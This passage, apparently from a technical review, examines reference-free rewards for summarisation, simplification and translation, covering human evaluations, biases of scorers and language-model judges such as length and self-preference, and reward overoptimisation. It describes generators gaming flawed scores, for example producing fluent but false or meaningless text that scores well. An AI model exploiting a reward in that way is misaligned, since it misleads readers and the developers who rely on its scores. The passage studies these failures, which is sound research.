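In their first test, five raters scored extractive summaries of 30 articles. The researchers told them to consider whether each summary was concise and contained the most important information. Journalists had written all the sentences, so the scores mostly reflect which sentences each system chose.

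| System | Reward | ROUGE-1 | Average mark | Articles on which it had the top mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTD | Learned from ratings | 39.6 | 2.52 | 70.0% |
| Refresh | ROUGE | 40.0 | 2.27 | 33.3% |
| Chen and Bansal's system, without rewriting | ROUGE | 41.5 | 1.66 | 6.7% |

The last column adds up to more than 100% because of ties. The raters ranked the systems in exactly the reverse of their ROUGE order. Repetition explains little of the low score of Chen and Bansal's system. Four of its 30 summaries contained redundant sentences and averaged 1.2, but leaving them out would raise its average to 1.73 at most.

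It is harder to say how much of NeuralTD's lead comes from the learned reward. The three systems use different algorithms, and NeuralTD trains afresh on every article it summarises. Böhm and colleagues also added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward for each of the article's first three sentences that the system selected. They had tried several bonus sizes and checked the resulting summaries by hand. News articles usually put the main facts first, so favouring the opening sentences is itself a good rule for relevance. The raters didn't see any summaries of only the first three sentences, which would have shown how well this rule works alone.

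The second test is cleaner because it compares two versions of Chen and Bansal's system with different rewards. Three raters scored summaries of 20 articles, this time for grammar and faithfulness as well as content and conciseness. The average score was 1.75 with the original ROUGE reward and 2.20 with the learned reward. The learned-reward summary scored higher for 15 articles, and the ROUGE-reward summary scored higher for three.

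The reward affected only which sentences the system picked, not how it rewrote them, so the improvement must come from better selection, including fewer redundant sentences. The method still used references to control length. Böhm and colleagues made the system stop adding sentences once its summary was 1.2 times as long as the human one, to match the length of the original system's summaries. This makes the comparison fairer, but a developer with no references would need another rule for length.

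Because the raters gave each summary a single mark, their marks also can't show whether faithfulness changed. A summariser could misreport articles as often as before, or more often, and still earn a higher mark by repeating itself less. In one case, the article said the boxer Manny Pacquiao had promised to be on time after his opponent, Floyd Mayweather, was nearly two hours late for a workout, but the summary said Mayweather had made the promise. Böhm and colleagues suspect that mistakes like this kept the marks for rewritten summaries below those for extracted ones.

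### Training without any human summaries

The Summary Loop gives a better idea of what a reference-free reward can do alone. Laban and colleagues started with GPT-2 and trained it on the coverage and fluency scores, with no human summaries and no imitation loss. The paper's first author then labelled errors in 200 summaries each from the Summary Loop and two systems trained by imitation, Pointer-Generator and Bottom-Up, without knowing which system had produced each summary. They didn't ask readers to rate the summaries.

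| System | Contradicts the article | Has an ungrammatical sentence | Average length of copied passages, in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-Generator | 11% | 7% | 25.2 |
| Bottom-Up | 31% | 15% | 14.8 |
| Summary Loop | 24% | 18% | 7.8 |

The Summary Loop produced the largest number of ungrammatical summaries, but it also did much more rewriting than the two imitation-trained systems, Bottom-Up and Pointer-Generator. Pointer-Generator mostly copied long passages, and copied text is usually grammatical and accurate. Laban and colleagues counted how often each system shortened a sentence, merged sentences, wrote a new one or altered a name, and how often the resulting summary was free of errors. The success rate was 59% for the Summary Loop, 50% for Bottom-Up and 72% for Pointer-Generator.

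The system looks better on its own scores. It beat the human summaries on both coverage (0.404 against 0.392) and fluency (0.627 against 0.612), even though nearly one in five of its summaries contained a badly formed sentence.

One author's labels are limited evidence, even with the systems' names hidden. The label for inaccuracy covered only contradictions, so the 24% may leave out unsupported additions. The labels also don't measure relevance, for which the only evidence is the coverage score and the overlap with human summaries. On ROUGE-1, which measures that overlap, the Summary Loop scored 37.7, a little below Pointer-Generator's 39.5 and Bottom-Up's 41.2.

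### A reading test for simplified news

For *Keep it Simple*, Laban and colleagues tested readers' comprehension instead of asking for their opinion of the text. Crowd workers each read four news texts of about 200 words and answered five multiple-choice questions on each, retrying until all five answers were right. Each text appeared in one of five versions, chosen at random: the original, a rewrite by Newsela's editors, or the output of one of three systems. After discarding submissions with ten or more retries, which suggested guessing, the researchers had 244 left, or about 49 per version.

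| Version | Seconds to finish | Attempts | Length relative to original | Speed, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 174.0 | 4.23 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Newsela's editors | 163.3 | 5.10 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| ACCESS, trained on 300,000 sentence pairs | 188.5 | 6.69 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2, trained to imitate Newsela | 161.0 | 4.70 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| *Keep it Simple* | 142.6 | 4.10 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

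Readers of the *Keep it Simple* versions finished 18% sooner than readers of the originals. They were also significantly faster than readers of the editors' rewrites and of ACCESS's output. But the *Keep it Simple* versions were 13% shorter than the originals, which may itself have saved time. The last column adjusts for length by assuming that time is proportional to it. At 87% of the original length, a text should take 0.87 × 174.0 = 151.4 seconds. Readers of the *Keep it Simple* versions took 142.6 seconds, and 151.4 / 142.6 = 1.06, so the adjusted advantage is only 6%. The human editors do best on this measure.

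This adjustment is probably too large. Readers spent part of the time answering questions, which doesn't take longer when the text is longer, and the correlation between length and time across the whole study was only 0.09. Without the adjustment, the readers were 174.0 / 142.6 = 1.22 times as fast. The effect of simpler wording is presumably between 6% and 22%.

Workers didn't need more attempts with the rewrites than with the originals, as they should have if the rewrites had often left out the answers. This is some evidence that the important content survived. However, the test covers only five facts per text, and workers averaged more than four attempts even on the originals, which suggests that many were guessing.

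One of the texts describes how libraries in St. Louis ran summer camps during the pandemic. The *Keep it Simple* version shortens the original's "brought camp into kids' homes" to "They brought camp in" and calls the coronavirus pandemic "the crisis". Despite the missing details, readers finished this version in 136 seconds on average, compared with 160 for the original. Laban and colleagues say their trained models still generate false statements, but they didn't measure how often.

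### Large language models

The generators in these studies were weak by current standards. Scialom and colleagues' summariser, for example, read only the first 400 tokens of each article. Today's language models write fluent prose before any reward training, so these rewards have even less room to improve readability and more room to worsen it.

Jeong and colleagues found a loss of this kind when they trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to simplify Wikipedia articles for language learners. They used no human raters. The table shows scores out of 100, averaged over English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. "Vocabulary" and "meaning" are the reward's vocabulary and entailment scores, and "coherence" is how natural two larger language models rated the text.

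| Training | Vocabulary | Meaning | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2 | 69.5 | 88.7 |
| All three rewards | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Without the meaning reward | 84.0 | 52.7 | 83.1 |
| Without the coherence reward | 88.6 | 79.4 | 54.6 |

The full reward made the vocabulary easier and raised the meaning score, but coherence fell by 5.6 points. Jeong and colleagues argue that some loss is inevitable because the judges compare each rewrite with the original and tend to score it lower the more it differs. The last row suggests that the loss would be far worse without the coherence reward. The model trained without it used easier words and kept most of the meaning, but the judges often found its writing unnatural.

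We don't know whether language learners would find the rewrites easier. All three measures correspond to parts of the reward, so we would expect them to improve, and one of the two judges is from the same family as the judge used in training. At the two easiest English levels, vocabulary coverage rose from 50.4% to 66.9%, which still leaves a third of the content words too hard. According to research cited by Jeong and colleagues, learners need to know 95% to 98% of the words in a text to read it fluently. The coverage score isn't directly comparable, because it leaves out names and common function words, but the gap suggests that the rewrites remain difficult for beginners.

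One rewrite for beginners, about the astronaut Judith Resnik, ends with "She died in the Space Shuttle Challenger problem." "Problem" gets a better vocabulary score than "disaster" because it is an easier word, but a human reader would notice at once that it is wrong. Jeong and colleagues present this as a failure and say that judging the system's real usefulness may require long-term tests with learners.

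Reference-based training in the same field has no better evidence from readers. In *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on SARI, which compares the words that a simplification adds, keeps and deletes with those in a human version. Before training, the model often kept writing until it reached the length limit. SARI frequently scored these outputs higher than the same outputs cut short, because extra text has more chances to match the reference. The researchers therefore added a length penalty, and training nearly eliminated the problem. That must have made the output more readable, but SARI rose only from 43.3 to 44.5 on a set of expert simplifications, in a single training run.

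Ayguadé Domingo and colleagues would have preferred a reference-free reward, but they knew of no suitable metric for Catalan. Jeong and colleagues' work on Korean and Japanese suggests a way to build such a reward, which would need a graded word list and a judge that knows Catalan well.

Researchers do without human raters partly because rating is slow. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) notes that rating even 100 samples per model can take weeks. It also shows that experts agree with each other about relevance much more than crowd workers do. Agreement between raters matters for the older results too, because Böhm and colleagues' comparison of the two rewards used three people and 20 articles.

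A language model can replace the raters, but it is a less independent judge if a similar model also guided the training. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), for example, gets its training labels from a language model that chooses one summary from each pair and is instructed to consider coherence, accuracy and coverage.

Recent studies of summarisation have better designs. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* compares three rewards on the same small Qwen model, with the same length penalty each time: one based on topics, a reward model trained on human preferences, and ROUGE. It therefore avoids Böhm and colleagues' problem of comparing rewards across different algorithms. *SCURank* (2026) compares summarisers trained with two ways of ranking candidate summaries. Three crowd workers per article rated faithfulness, conciseness and completeness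 separately, then chose the summary they preferred.

The instructions in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) also separate faithfulness from informativeness and coherence, and they tell raters not to lower a summary's coherence score just because it is long. Researchers could use ratings like these to check whether a reward had improved relevance but reduced accuracy. They can't check this with Scialom and colleagues' ratings or Böhm and colleagues' overall marks.

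### The results side by side

| Study | Reward | Who judged | Readability | Relevance | Faithfulness checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scialom and colleagues, fitted weights | Questions and ROUGE-L, with half the loss from imitation | 3 people, 50 articles | 6.96, against 7.07 for imitation | 6.21, against 5.82 | No |
| Scialom and colleagues, with test articles | The same, but questions alone for half the texts | 3 people, 50 articles | 6.89, against 7.07 | 6.80, against 5.82 | No |
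| Böhm and colleagues, extractive | Learned from ratings, with a bonus for opening sentences | 5 people, 30 articles | Not rated | Overall mark of 2.52, against 2.27 and 1.66 | No |
| Böhm and colleagues, abstractive | Learned from ratings, with a length cap from the reference | 3 people, 20 articles | Overall mark of 2.20, against 1.75 | Part of the same mark | Only as part of the overall mark |
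| Laban and colleagues, Summary Loop | Coverage and fluency | First author, 200 summaries per system | 18% ungrammatical, against 7% and 15% | Not rated | Contradictions in 24%, against 11% and 31% |
| Laban and colleagues, *Keep it Simple* | Simplicity, fluency and coverage | Crowd workers, 244 submissions | 142.6 seconds, against 174.0 for the original | 4.10 attempts at the questions, against 4.23 | Only through the questions |
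| Jeong and colleagues | Vocabulary, meaning and coherence | No people; automatic scores and model judges | Coherence of 83.1, against 88.7 before training | Meaning score of 80.6, against 69.5 | Only by the entailment model used in the reward |

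## Why can fluent but unfaithful text score well?

Most scorers measure features that usually accompany accuracy, such as shared names, familiar phrasing and long copied passages, rather than testing directly whether a text is true to its source. A false sentence can have all of these features, so it can score well even before training pushes a generator towards such sentences.

### The right words in the wrong roles

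The Summary Loop's reward is 5 × coverage + fluency, where coverage is the extra share of blanked-out words that a model can restore with the summary's help. Laban and colleagues illustrate coverage with summaries of the article about Chile's president from their three summarisers, which had different word limits:

| Word limit | Summary | Coverage | 5 × coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | "Pinera cancelled the APEC summit at Santiago." | 0.22 | 1.10 |
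| 24 | "Pinera said Chileans have been canceled the hosting of the APEC summit …" | 0.33 | 1.65 |
| 45 | Two grammatical sentences about the summit and the protests | 0.39 | 1.95 |

Much of the garbled summary's lead over the correct one above it comes from length, since it has 20 words and the correct one has seven. Per word, the correct summary earns nearly twice as much coverage. But the garbled phrase also raises the score. The article says the president has "canceled the hosting of" the events, and both "canceled" and "hosting" are among the blanks. The summariser copied the phrase into a sentence where it makes no sense, but the phrase still supplies both missing words.

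These summaries never competed with each other, because each came from a different summariser. A fairer test of the reward would keep the length the same and change only who did what. Take an invented article about a schoolgirl, Lena Holt, who beat a chess champion, Viktor Petrov, and two possible summaries:

- "Schoolgirl Lena Holt beat chess champion Viktor Petrov."
- "Chess champion Viktor Petrov beat schoolgirl Lena Holt."

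The two summaries contain the same eight words, so suppose that both have a coverage of 0.25. A language model may well find the false one more probable, because champions usually beat schoolgirls. If the true summary has a fluency of 0.60 and the false one 0.66, the totals are

true summary: 5 × 0.25 + 0.60 = 1.85

false summary: 5 × 0.25 + 0.66 = 1.91

News is often about unexpected events, so a fluency score may regularly favour the more ordinary version of a story.

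Equal coverage for the two summaries is an assumption. The model that fills in the blanks reads the summary's words in order, so the swap might lead it to put a name in the wrong blank. If the 15 chosen words account for 30 blanks in the article, one extra mistake lowers the altered summary's coverage by 0.033 and its total by 0.17, which would put the true summary ahead. But this would be luck, because the model learned to fill in blanks using each article's own opening words and was not trained to handle a summary that contradicts the article.

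Real systems also make such swaps. A summary from Böhm and colleagues attributed Pacquiao's promise to Mayweather. The article's sentence names both boxers, and the summary copies the words "has promised to be on time" from it. A scorer that checks for names or copied phrases would not detect the error.

Translation scorers can miss similar errors. Ito and colleagues describe KoBE, which checks whether the people, places and things in the source match those in the translation. They note that this kind of comparison misses an added "not". They also cite a study in which COMET-QE, a scorer trained on human ratings, was good at detecting wrong word order but poor at detecting numbers that differed from the source. If a translation of the Goldsmith article gave his share of the vote as 17% instead of 70%, the sentence would be just as fluent, and COMET-QE might not score it much lower.

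### Copying, length and predictability

A scorer can match human ratings on one test and still be a poor measure of quality. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a chatbot test in which every reply is either professionally written or ungrammatical nonsense. A simple grammar checker would do extremely well on this test, but it would be little use for choosing between two grammatical replies. The paper calls grammar a "spurious correlate" here because it correlates with quality in the test but not in a more carefully designed set of texts.

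One study used human ratings of news summaries from 16 systems to test whether two faithfulness scorers track copying more closely than faithfulness. FactCC is an entailment model trained on automatically altered sentences. DAE checks whether the article supports each grammatical link between words in the summary. FactCC's scores correlated at 0.36 with the human ratings but at 0.59 with density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. For DAE, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC.

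These correlations don't prove that the scorers rely on copying. Human ratings are noisy, so even an excellent scorer might correlate only modestly with them, while a program can measure copying exactly. Copying is also a reasonable clue, because a copied sentence is usually accurate.

Comparing whole systems gives stronger evidence. Durmus and colleagues tested how often each measure ranked two systems in the same order as the human raters did. They then repeated the test using only systems that were fairly faithful (above 4.5 out of 5) and reworded more (a density below 30).

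| Measure | All pairs of systems | Pairs of faithful systems that reword |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the summary's words found in the article | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC's method with a newer language model | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Both scorers do well across all pairs, but so does density. In the smaller group, where the systems copy to a similar degree, density is no longer useful and both scorers do worse than random guessing, which would get about half the pairs right. The group contains only some of the 16 systems, so a different selection would probably change the exact percentages. Still, this comparison is the most relevant one for current generators, which reword nearly everything.

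The last row of the table shows a partial remedy. Durmus and colleagues trained a model to predict faithfulness while a second component tried to predict density from the same internal representation. Each update changed the representation to make density harder to predict. This reduced the scorer's correlation with density to 0.28. The row above shows the same model without the second component, so adding it probably explains the improvement from 27.7% to 59.2%. But the scorer still got about two in five pairs wrong, and the method removes only shortcuts that researchers have already identified.

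Length and predictability can distort the scores of chatbot replies in the same way. On one set of conversations, a simple combination of a reply's length and its perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is to a language model) agreed with human ratings significantly better than any of the three trained scorers. Neither length nor perplexity takes into account what the other speaker said. But the results varied a lot between datasets, and on another set the best trained scorer did slightly better than the combination.

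Perplexity has problems even as a measure of fluency. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found that short texts tend to have much higher perplexity than long ones, and that repeating a passage lowers it. The Summary Loop's fluency formula illustrates the effect of repetition. Suppose it gives a score of 1 at an average log-probability of −2 and 0 at −7. A 20-token summary averaging −3.5 then scores 0.7. If the summary repeats itself word for word, the language model can easily predict the second copy, so its tokens might average −0.5. The average for all 40 tokens is then −2.0, and fluency rises to 1.0, the maximum. To discourage this, Laban and colleagues deducted 2 points from any summary that repeated a three-word sequence.

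A penalty for length is harder to get right, because a longer summary often does contain more of the article. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) proposes a reference-free score with the factor

length factor = 1 / (1 + exp(20 × summary length / article length − 10))

The length penalty multiplies the score by 0.5 for a summary half as long as the article, but by 0.9975 for one a fifth as long and 0.9997 for one a tenth as long. It therefore stops a system from copying out most of the article, but barely affects padding within the normal range of summary lengths.

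### What language-model judges prefer

A prompted language model can check a text against its source for false statements, so it should be less dependent on copying. But it has its own biases. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured longer texts or their own writing, or changed their choice when the order of the answers changed.

Length affects language-model judges more than it affects people, at least in ratings of verbosity. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared how language models and people rated the same samples of model output. Verbosity ratings had a correlation with length of 0.87 for the models and 0.44 for the people, who presumably also considered whether the extra words were useful. This suggests that a judge may respond to length when the developer wants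 it to assess something subtler. It doesn't show that judges prefer long texts, since a text can be both verbose and bad.

According to the same paper, averaging several judges doesn't remove a bias they share. If five judges each add half a point for a confident tone, their average is also half a point too high. Reversing the order of two answers doesn't remove this bias either, because it corrects only for position.

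Self-preference is difficult to measure because a model's own text may deserve the high rating the model gives it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to separate bias from quality by subtracting the consensus score of several strong models from the judge's score. If a judge gives its own answers 8.2 on average and the other models give them 7.6, the bias is 0.6. By this measure, models showed some self-preference both before and after the training that turns them into assistants. But the consensus also comes from language models, so this method can't detect a preference they all share.

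Human ratings provide a more independent standard. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses them to check how LLMs judge code summaries. CodeLlama 7B rated the content of its own summaries 1.14 points higher on average than the median human rater did, and it was most biased against GPT-4's summaries. Judges from the GPT family overrated nearly everything, including summaries written by people. Human raters gave the human-written summaries an average of only 2.97, lower than they gave most of the models' summaries, so a judge that prefers a model's summary to a human one may be right.

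Not every model favours its own text. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compared each judge's scores for its own summaries with the average from other judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries above that average, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own below it.

A bias's effect on training depends on whether it applies equally to all of a generator's outputs. Suppose a model judges eight of its own summaries in a GRPO group and adds 1.14 points to each. The group's mean also rises by 1.14, so the advantages don't change. A preference for longer or more polished summaries doesn't cancel, because it raises some of the eight scores more than others. Even an equal bonus can do harm if a developer builds DPO pairs from both human and machine texts, because only the machine texts get the bonus.

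In *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), judge models made over 94,000 choices between human summaries and 6,744 machine-written ones. The less wording the two summaries shared, the more the judges preferred the machine's. This held for all but one of the judges, and it also held when a small model wrote the summary. Part of the pattern is unsurprising, because judges have little reason to prefer either of two nearly identical summaries. When the summaries were similar, judges tended to choose by position, with larger models favouring the last one and smaller models the first. But when the summaries differed clearly, the judges leaned towards the machine's.

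*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* found the opposite overall. Five models judged summaries written by people and by each other, and the researchers excluded each model's ratings of its own work. Human summaries won 70% to 95% of their comparisons with each model's summaries, slightly more than the 66% to 90% they won with human raters. The judges consistently rated human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but the models' summaries did better in some comparisons of coherence and conciseness. The two studies used different articles and models, so they don't directly contradict each other. Rating each quality separately may also have helped, because it forced the judges to consider content apart from form.

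Combining such ratings into one reward can hide a loss of faithfulness. Here is an invented example with marks out of 5:

| | Informative | Faithful | Coherent | Concise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, accurate summary | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.75 |
| Polished summary with an error | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.25 |

The judge takes two marks off the polished summary for its error, but that summary still gets the higher reward. Doubling the weight of faithfulness would only tie the summaries at 4.0, so the accurate one would win only if faithfulness had more than twice the weight of each of the other qualities.

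### A scorer is also a generator

Deutsch and colleagues argue that every reference-free scorer has a deeper problem. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A text generator has a function that scores possible outputs for a source, and a search procedure that looks for a high-scoring one. For a translation model, the function is usually the probability of the translation.
2. A reference-free scorer is also a function of the source and the output, r(x, y). Adding a search procedure turns it into a generator.
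3. The best output of this generator gets the highest possible score by definition.
4. If the scorer is wrong about some texts, its best output may be one of them.
5. A better text, including one by a human, will then get a lower score. Other systems can raise their scores by becoming more like the scorer's generator instead of by becoming more accurate.

A reference-based scorer is different because it also needs y*, which a generator doesn't have when it translates a new text.

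Deutsch and colleagues tested the argument on three scorers. The simplest case is Prism-src, which scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model. That model can simply write its own translation, and the result will be close to the best possible one by its own measure. One German sentence says that a man isn't ill, "er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater". "Kater" can mean a hangover or a tomcat. These are the scores for the model's translation and the human one, along with a second pair about a football match:

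| Translation | Written by | Prism-src |
|---|---|---|
| "… he has only one powerful cat." | Model | −0.4 |
| "… he only has quite a hangover." | Human | −1.6 |
| "And defended with man and mouse against Mainz." | Model | −0.4 |
| "And threw everything they had into our defense." | Human | −4.8 |

A score of −0.4 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.67 per token, and −1.6 to 0.20. The model wrote "cat" because it assigned that word a high probability, and the score is high for the same reason, so it can't reveal the mistake. In the second pair, the model literally translated "mit Mann und Maus", a German idiom for using every available means. The human translation leaves out Mainz, so it may deserve some penalty, but −4.8 corresponds to a typical probability of only 0.008 per token.

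COMET-QE scores translations but can't write them, so Deutsch and colleagues used it to choose among several that a Facebook system had written. From German to English, the chosen translations had an average COMET-QE score of 0.478, which is 38% higher than the best score of any system in the 2019 competition, 0.347.

The third scorer, QuestEval, generates questions from both the article and the summary, then checks whether the other text gives the same answers. The researchers built summaries to score highly on QuestEval by repeatedly adding whichever sentence from the article raised the score most. These summaries had the highest QuestEval scores on both datasets, but their ROUGE-2 scores were among the lowest on one of them.

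Even systems that were not optimised for these scores often scored higher than the human references. In German-to-English translation, only one competing system scored lower than the references on Prism-src. On QuestEval, nearly all the summarisers scored higher than the human summaries.

A further test supports the last step of the argument. The researchers treated each scorer's best output as a human reference and used reference-based scores to compare other systems with it. On average, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.95 with those from Prism-src, 0.92 with COMET-QE and 0.88 with QuestEval. Scoring without a reference was therefore much like scoring against a machine-written reference. But good translations tend to resemble each other, so using a fairly good machine translation as the reference would produce a ranking similar to that of any scorer that measures quality. The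 high correlations alone don't show that the scorers reward the machine's mistakes.

### How serious is the problem?

The first three steps are true of any reference-free scorer, even a perfect one. But the output that a perfect scorer rated highest would be the best possible translation. The harm therefore depends on the scorer's errors and how easily a search finds them.

Choosing the text with the highest score tends to favor the scorer's errors as well as real quality. Suppose a scorer's rating is the sum of a translation's true quality and a random error, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a developer generates eight translations and keeps the one with the highest score, its rating will be about 2.0 on average. About 1.0 of that is real quality and the other 1.0 is error, so the translation has improved by only half as much as its score. With a more accurate scorer,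 a larger share of the gain would be real.

It isn't clear how large that share was for COMET-QE. Deutsch and colleagues judged the translations their searches chose with reference-based scores, mainly because new human ratings would have been too expensive, and they acknowledge this limitation. By those scores, the translations were often average or worse. But reference-based scores are higher for texts that resemble the reference, so they may have been too low for some good translations. The rise from 0.347 to 0.478 shows that the COMET-QE score is easy to raise, but not that quality fell.

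The assumption that human text is better is also questionable. About three quarters of the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues checked contained material that the article didn't support, and a faithfulness scorer should give those summaries low scores. The assumption is more reasonable for the translations, though, and the hangover example shows that at least some of their low scores were undeserved.

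COMET-QE was less biased against human translations than Prism-src, perhaps because it learned from ratings that included some of human translations. This supports the view that the bias depends on how developers build a scorer. The lower bias doesn't make COMET-QE safe to maximise, since its score rose sharply when the researchers used it to choose translations.

Deutsch and colleagues mainly object to using these scores to measure progress. They recommend collecting references for that purpose and using reference-free scores only to diagnose problems. But they accept that some qualities don't need a reference. Checking whether a summary is faithful means comparing it with the article, and a human summary adds no obvious benefit. They don't offer a way to automate this comparison that avoids the same weaknesses.

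The contrast between reference-based and reference-free scorers is weaker in training. A generator can't see the reference for a new text, but a developer who trains it on ROUGE has a reference for every training text. The generator can therefore learn to exploit ROUGE's errors too, as Scialom and colleagues' summariser probably did when it began to write meaningless text.

*Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Agrawal, Foster and colleagues, 2021) starts with an obvious objection to scoring translations with a translation model: if the model can recognise a better translation, one could just use it to translate. One answer is that the model might be too large or slow for everyday use. A more interesting answer is that it may be able to rank translations that are better than its own.

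They tested this with a larger version of the model behind Prism-src. Its own translations were about average among the systems in the 2019 competition, as measured by BLEU. But it was about as good as BLEU at ranking those systems, even though BLEU had human references. The table covers 885 pairs of systems that differed significantly in human ratings:

| Scorer | Uses a reference? | Right order | Wrong order | No significant difference |
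|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Yes | 768 | 37 | 80 |
| Larger Prism model | No | 778 | 61 | 46 |

The larger model ranked 88% of the pairs correctly, compared with BLEU's 87%, but the model also ranked more pairs incorrectly. When the model found a significant difference, it was right 93% of the time, while BLEU was right 95% of the time.

Agrawal and colleagues also tested whether their model ranked systems too high when their translations resembled its own. They measured how much each competing system's translations overlapped with the model's. The model ranked some of the most similar systems too high and others too low, so they found no strong bias. They suggest that training on 39 languages had made their model different enough from most of the competitors. That difference doesn't exist when a developer uses the same model to generate and score text.

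Deutsch and colleagues respond that their high correlations show the bias exists, even if it didn't harm the rankings in the earlier study. Both could be right, because a model can give higher scores to translations like its own and still rank systems well, as long as the better systems' translations are also more like its own.

The results of Agrawal and colleagues are less reassuring for rewards, because they tested their model only on whole systems, while a training reward has to score a single output. They averaged the scores of about 1,600 sentences per system, which removes most random errors. On a selection of language pairs, their model's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.807 with 800 sentences to 0.720 with 100.

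Better scorers make fewer mistakes. When Agrawal and colleagues increased their model from 473 million to 1.8 billion parameters, its average correlation with human ratings of systems rose from 0.808 to 0.883. For English-to-German translation, a much stronger translation model reached 0.913, compared with 0.730 for a multilingual model similar to the original Prism-src. The language models that led the 2026 competition for translation scorers are far more capable than any of these, and they evaluate the finished translation instead of calculating their probability of generating it.

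Checking a text can be easier than writing it. Someone who knows no German can tell that "he is not sick, he has only one powerful cat" is probably a mistranslation. A judge could notice this too, even if it would have had trouble translating "Kater", which can mean "tomcat" or "hangover". But this works only when the error makes the text sound odd. "Chess champion Viktor Petrov beat schoolgirl Lena Holt" sounds plausible, so a judge can tell that it is false only by finding the result in the article.

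## What happens when a generator is trained hard against such a score?

At first the text usually improves. With more training, the score may keep rising while the text stops improving and then gets worse. This is called overoptimisation, and researchers have documented it in translation, summarisation and question generation. Simple rules prevent the crudest failures, but none of the general remedies reliably prevents fluent but false statements.

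### How training finds a scorer's errors

An error that hardly matters in a test of the scorer can dominate training. Suppose a scorer greatly overrates one kind of bad translation, which the generator produces once in 100 attempts. In a test on 1,000 translations, the scorer would overrate about ten of them, and its scores could still agree well with human ratings.

Now suppose a developer draws eight translations of each source, keeps the one with the highest score and trains the generator to imitate it. The chance that at least one of the eight is of the overrated kind is 1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7%, and whenever any are present, one of them is selected. If the generator learned to produce bad translations as often as they were selected, 7.7% of its translations would be bad. In the next round, 47% of the selected translations would be bad, and in the round after that, 99%. Real training changes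 the generator less in each round, but the error compounds in the same way.

Random errors are less harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what happens when a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

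In the earlier example of choosing among eight translations, this fraction was one half. The fraction is never negative, so noise of this kind wastes effort but can't make the text worse. For quality to fall, the scorer must overrate some kinds of text much more than others, and the generator must be able to learn to produce them. Scorers learn mostly from ordinary outputs, few of which are in the wrong language or repeat one phrase ten times. As the generator moves away from ordinary outputs, the scorer's results on its original test become a poor guide to its accuracy on the new ones.

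### The curve of true quality

Tracking true quality during training would take a very large number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 generator against a smaller model's score and tracked the gold score, which rose and later fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

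They found formulas for the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the current generator and the starting one:

gain in gold score with best-of-n selection = d × (α − β × d)

gain in gold score with reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves early on, and β how fast the scorer's errors eat into the gain. This is the selection formula with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25:

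| d | KL divergence | Outputs to choose from (n) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Gao and colleagues fitted the selection formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. Böhm and colleagues trained their scorer on at most 5,000 pairs, not far above that threshold, although they had only a small network to train. A larger generator gained less from training because it started out better. It didn't exploit the scorer more, since its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the start.

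The gold model shares its architecture with the smaller ones, so it may miss some of the same flaws that people would notice. The tasks were also general instructions, with no source text to misreport. The shape of the curve is therefore better established than any particular numbers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding an explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore can't look up how much training a given set of ratings will support.

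The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the eventual decline "a structural guarantee" for any flawed score. This is too strong, since a score with purely random errors is also flawed but doesn't produce a decline. Even if a decline would eventually come, a developer may finish training before reaching it.

### Translations in the wrong language

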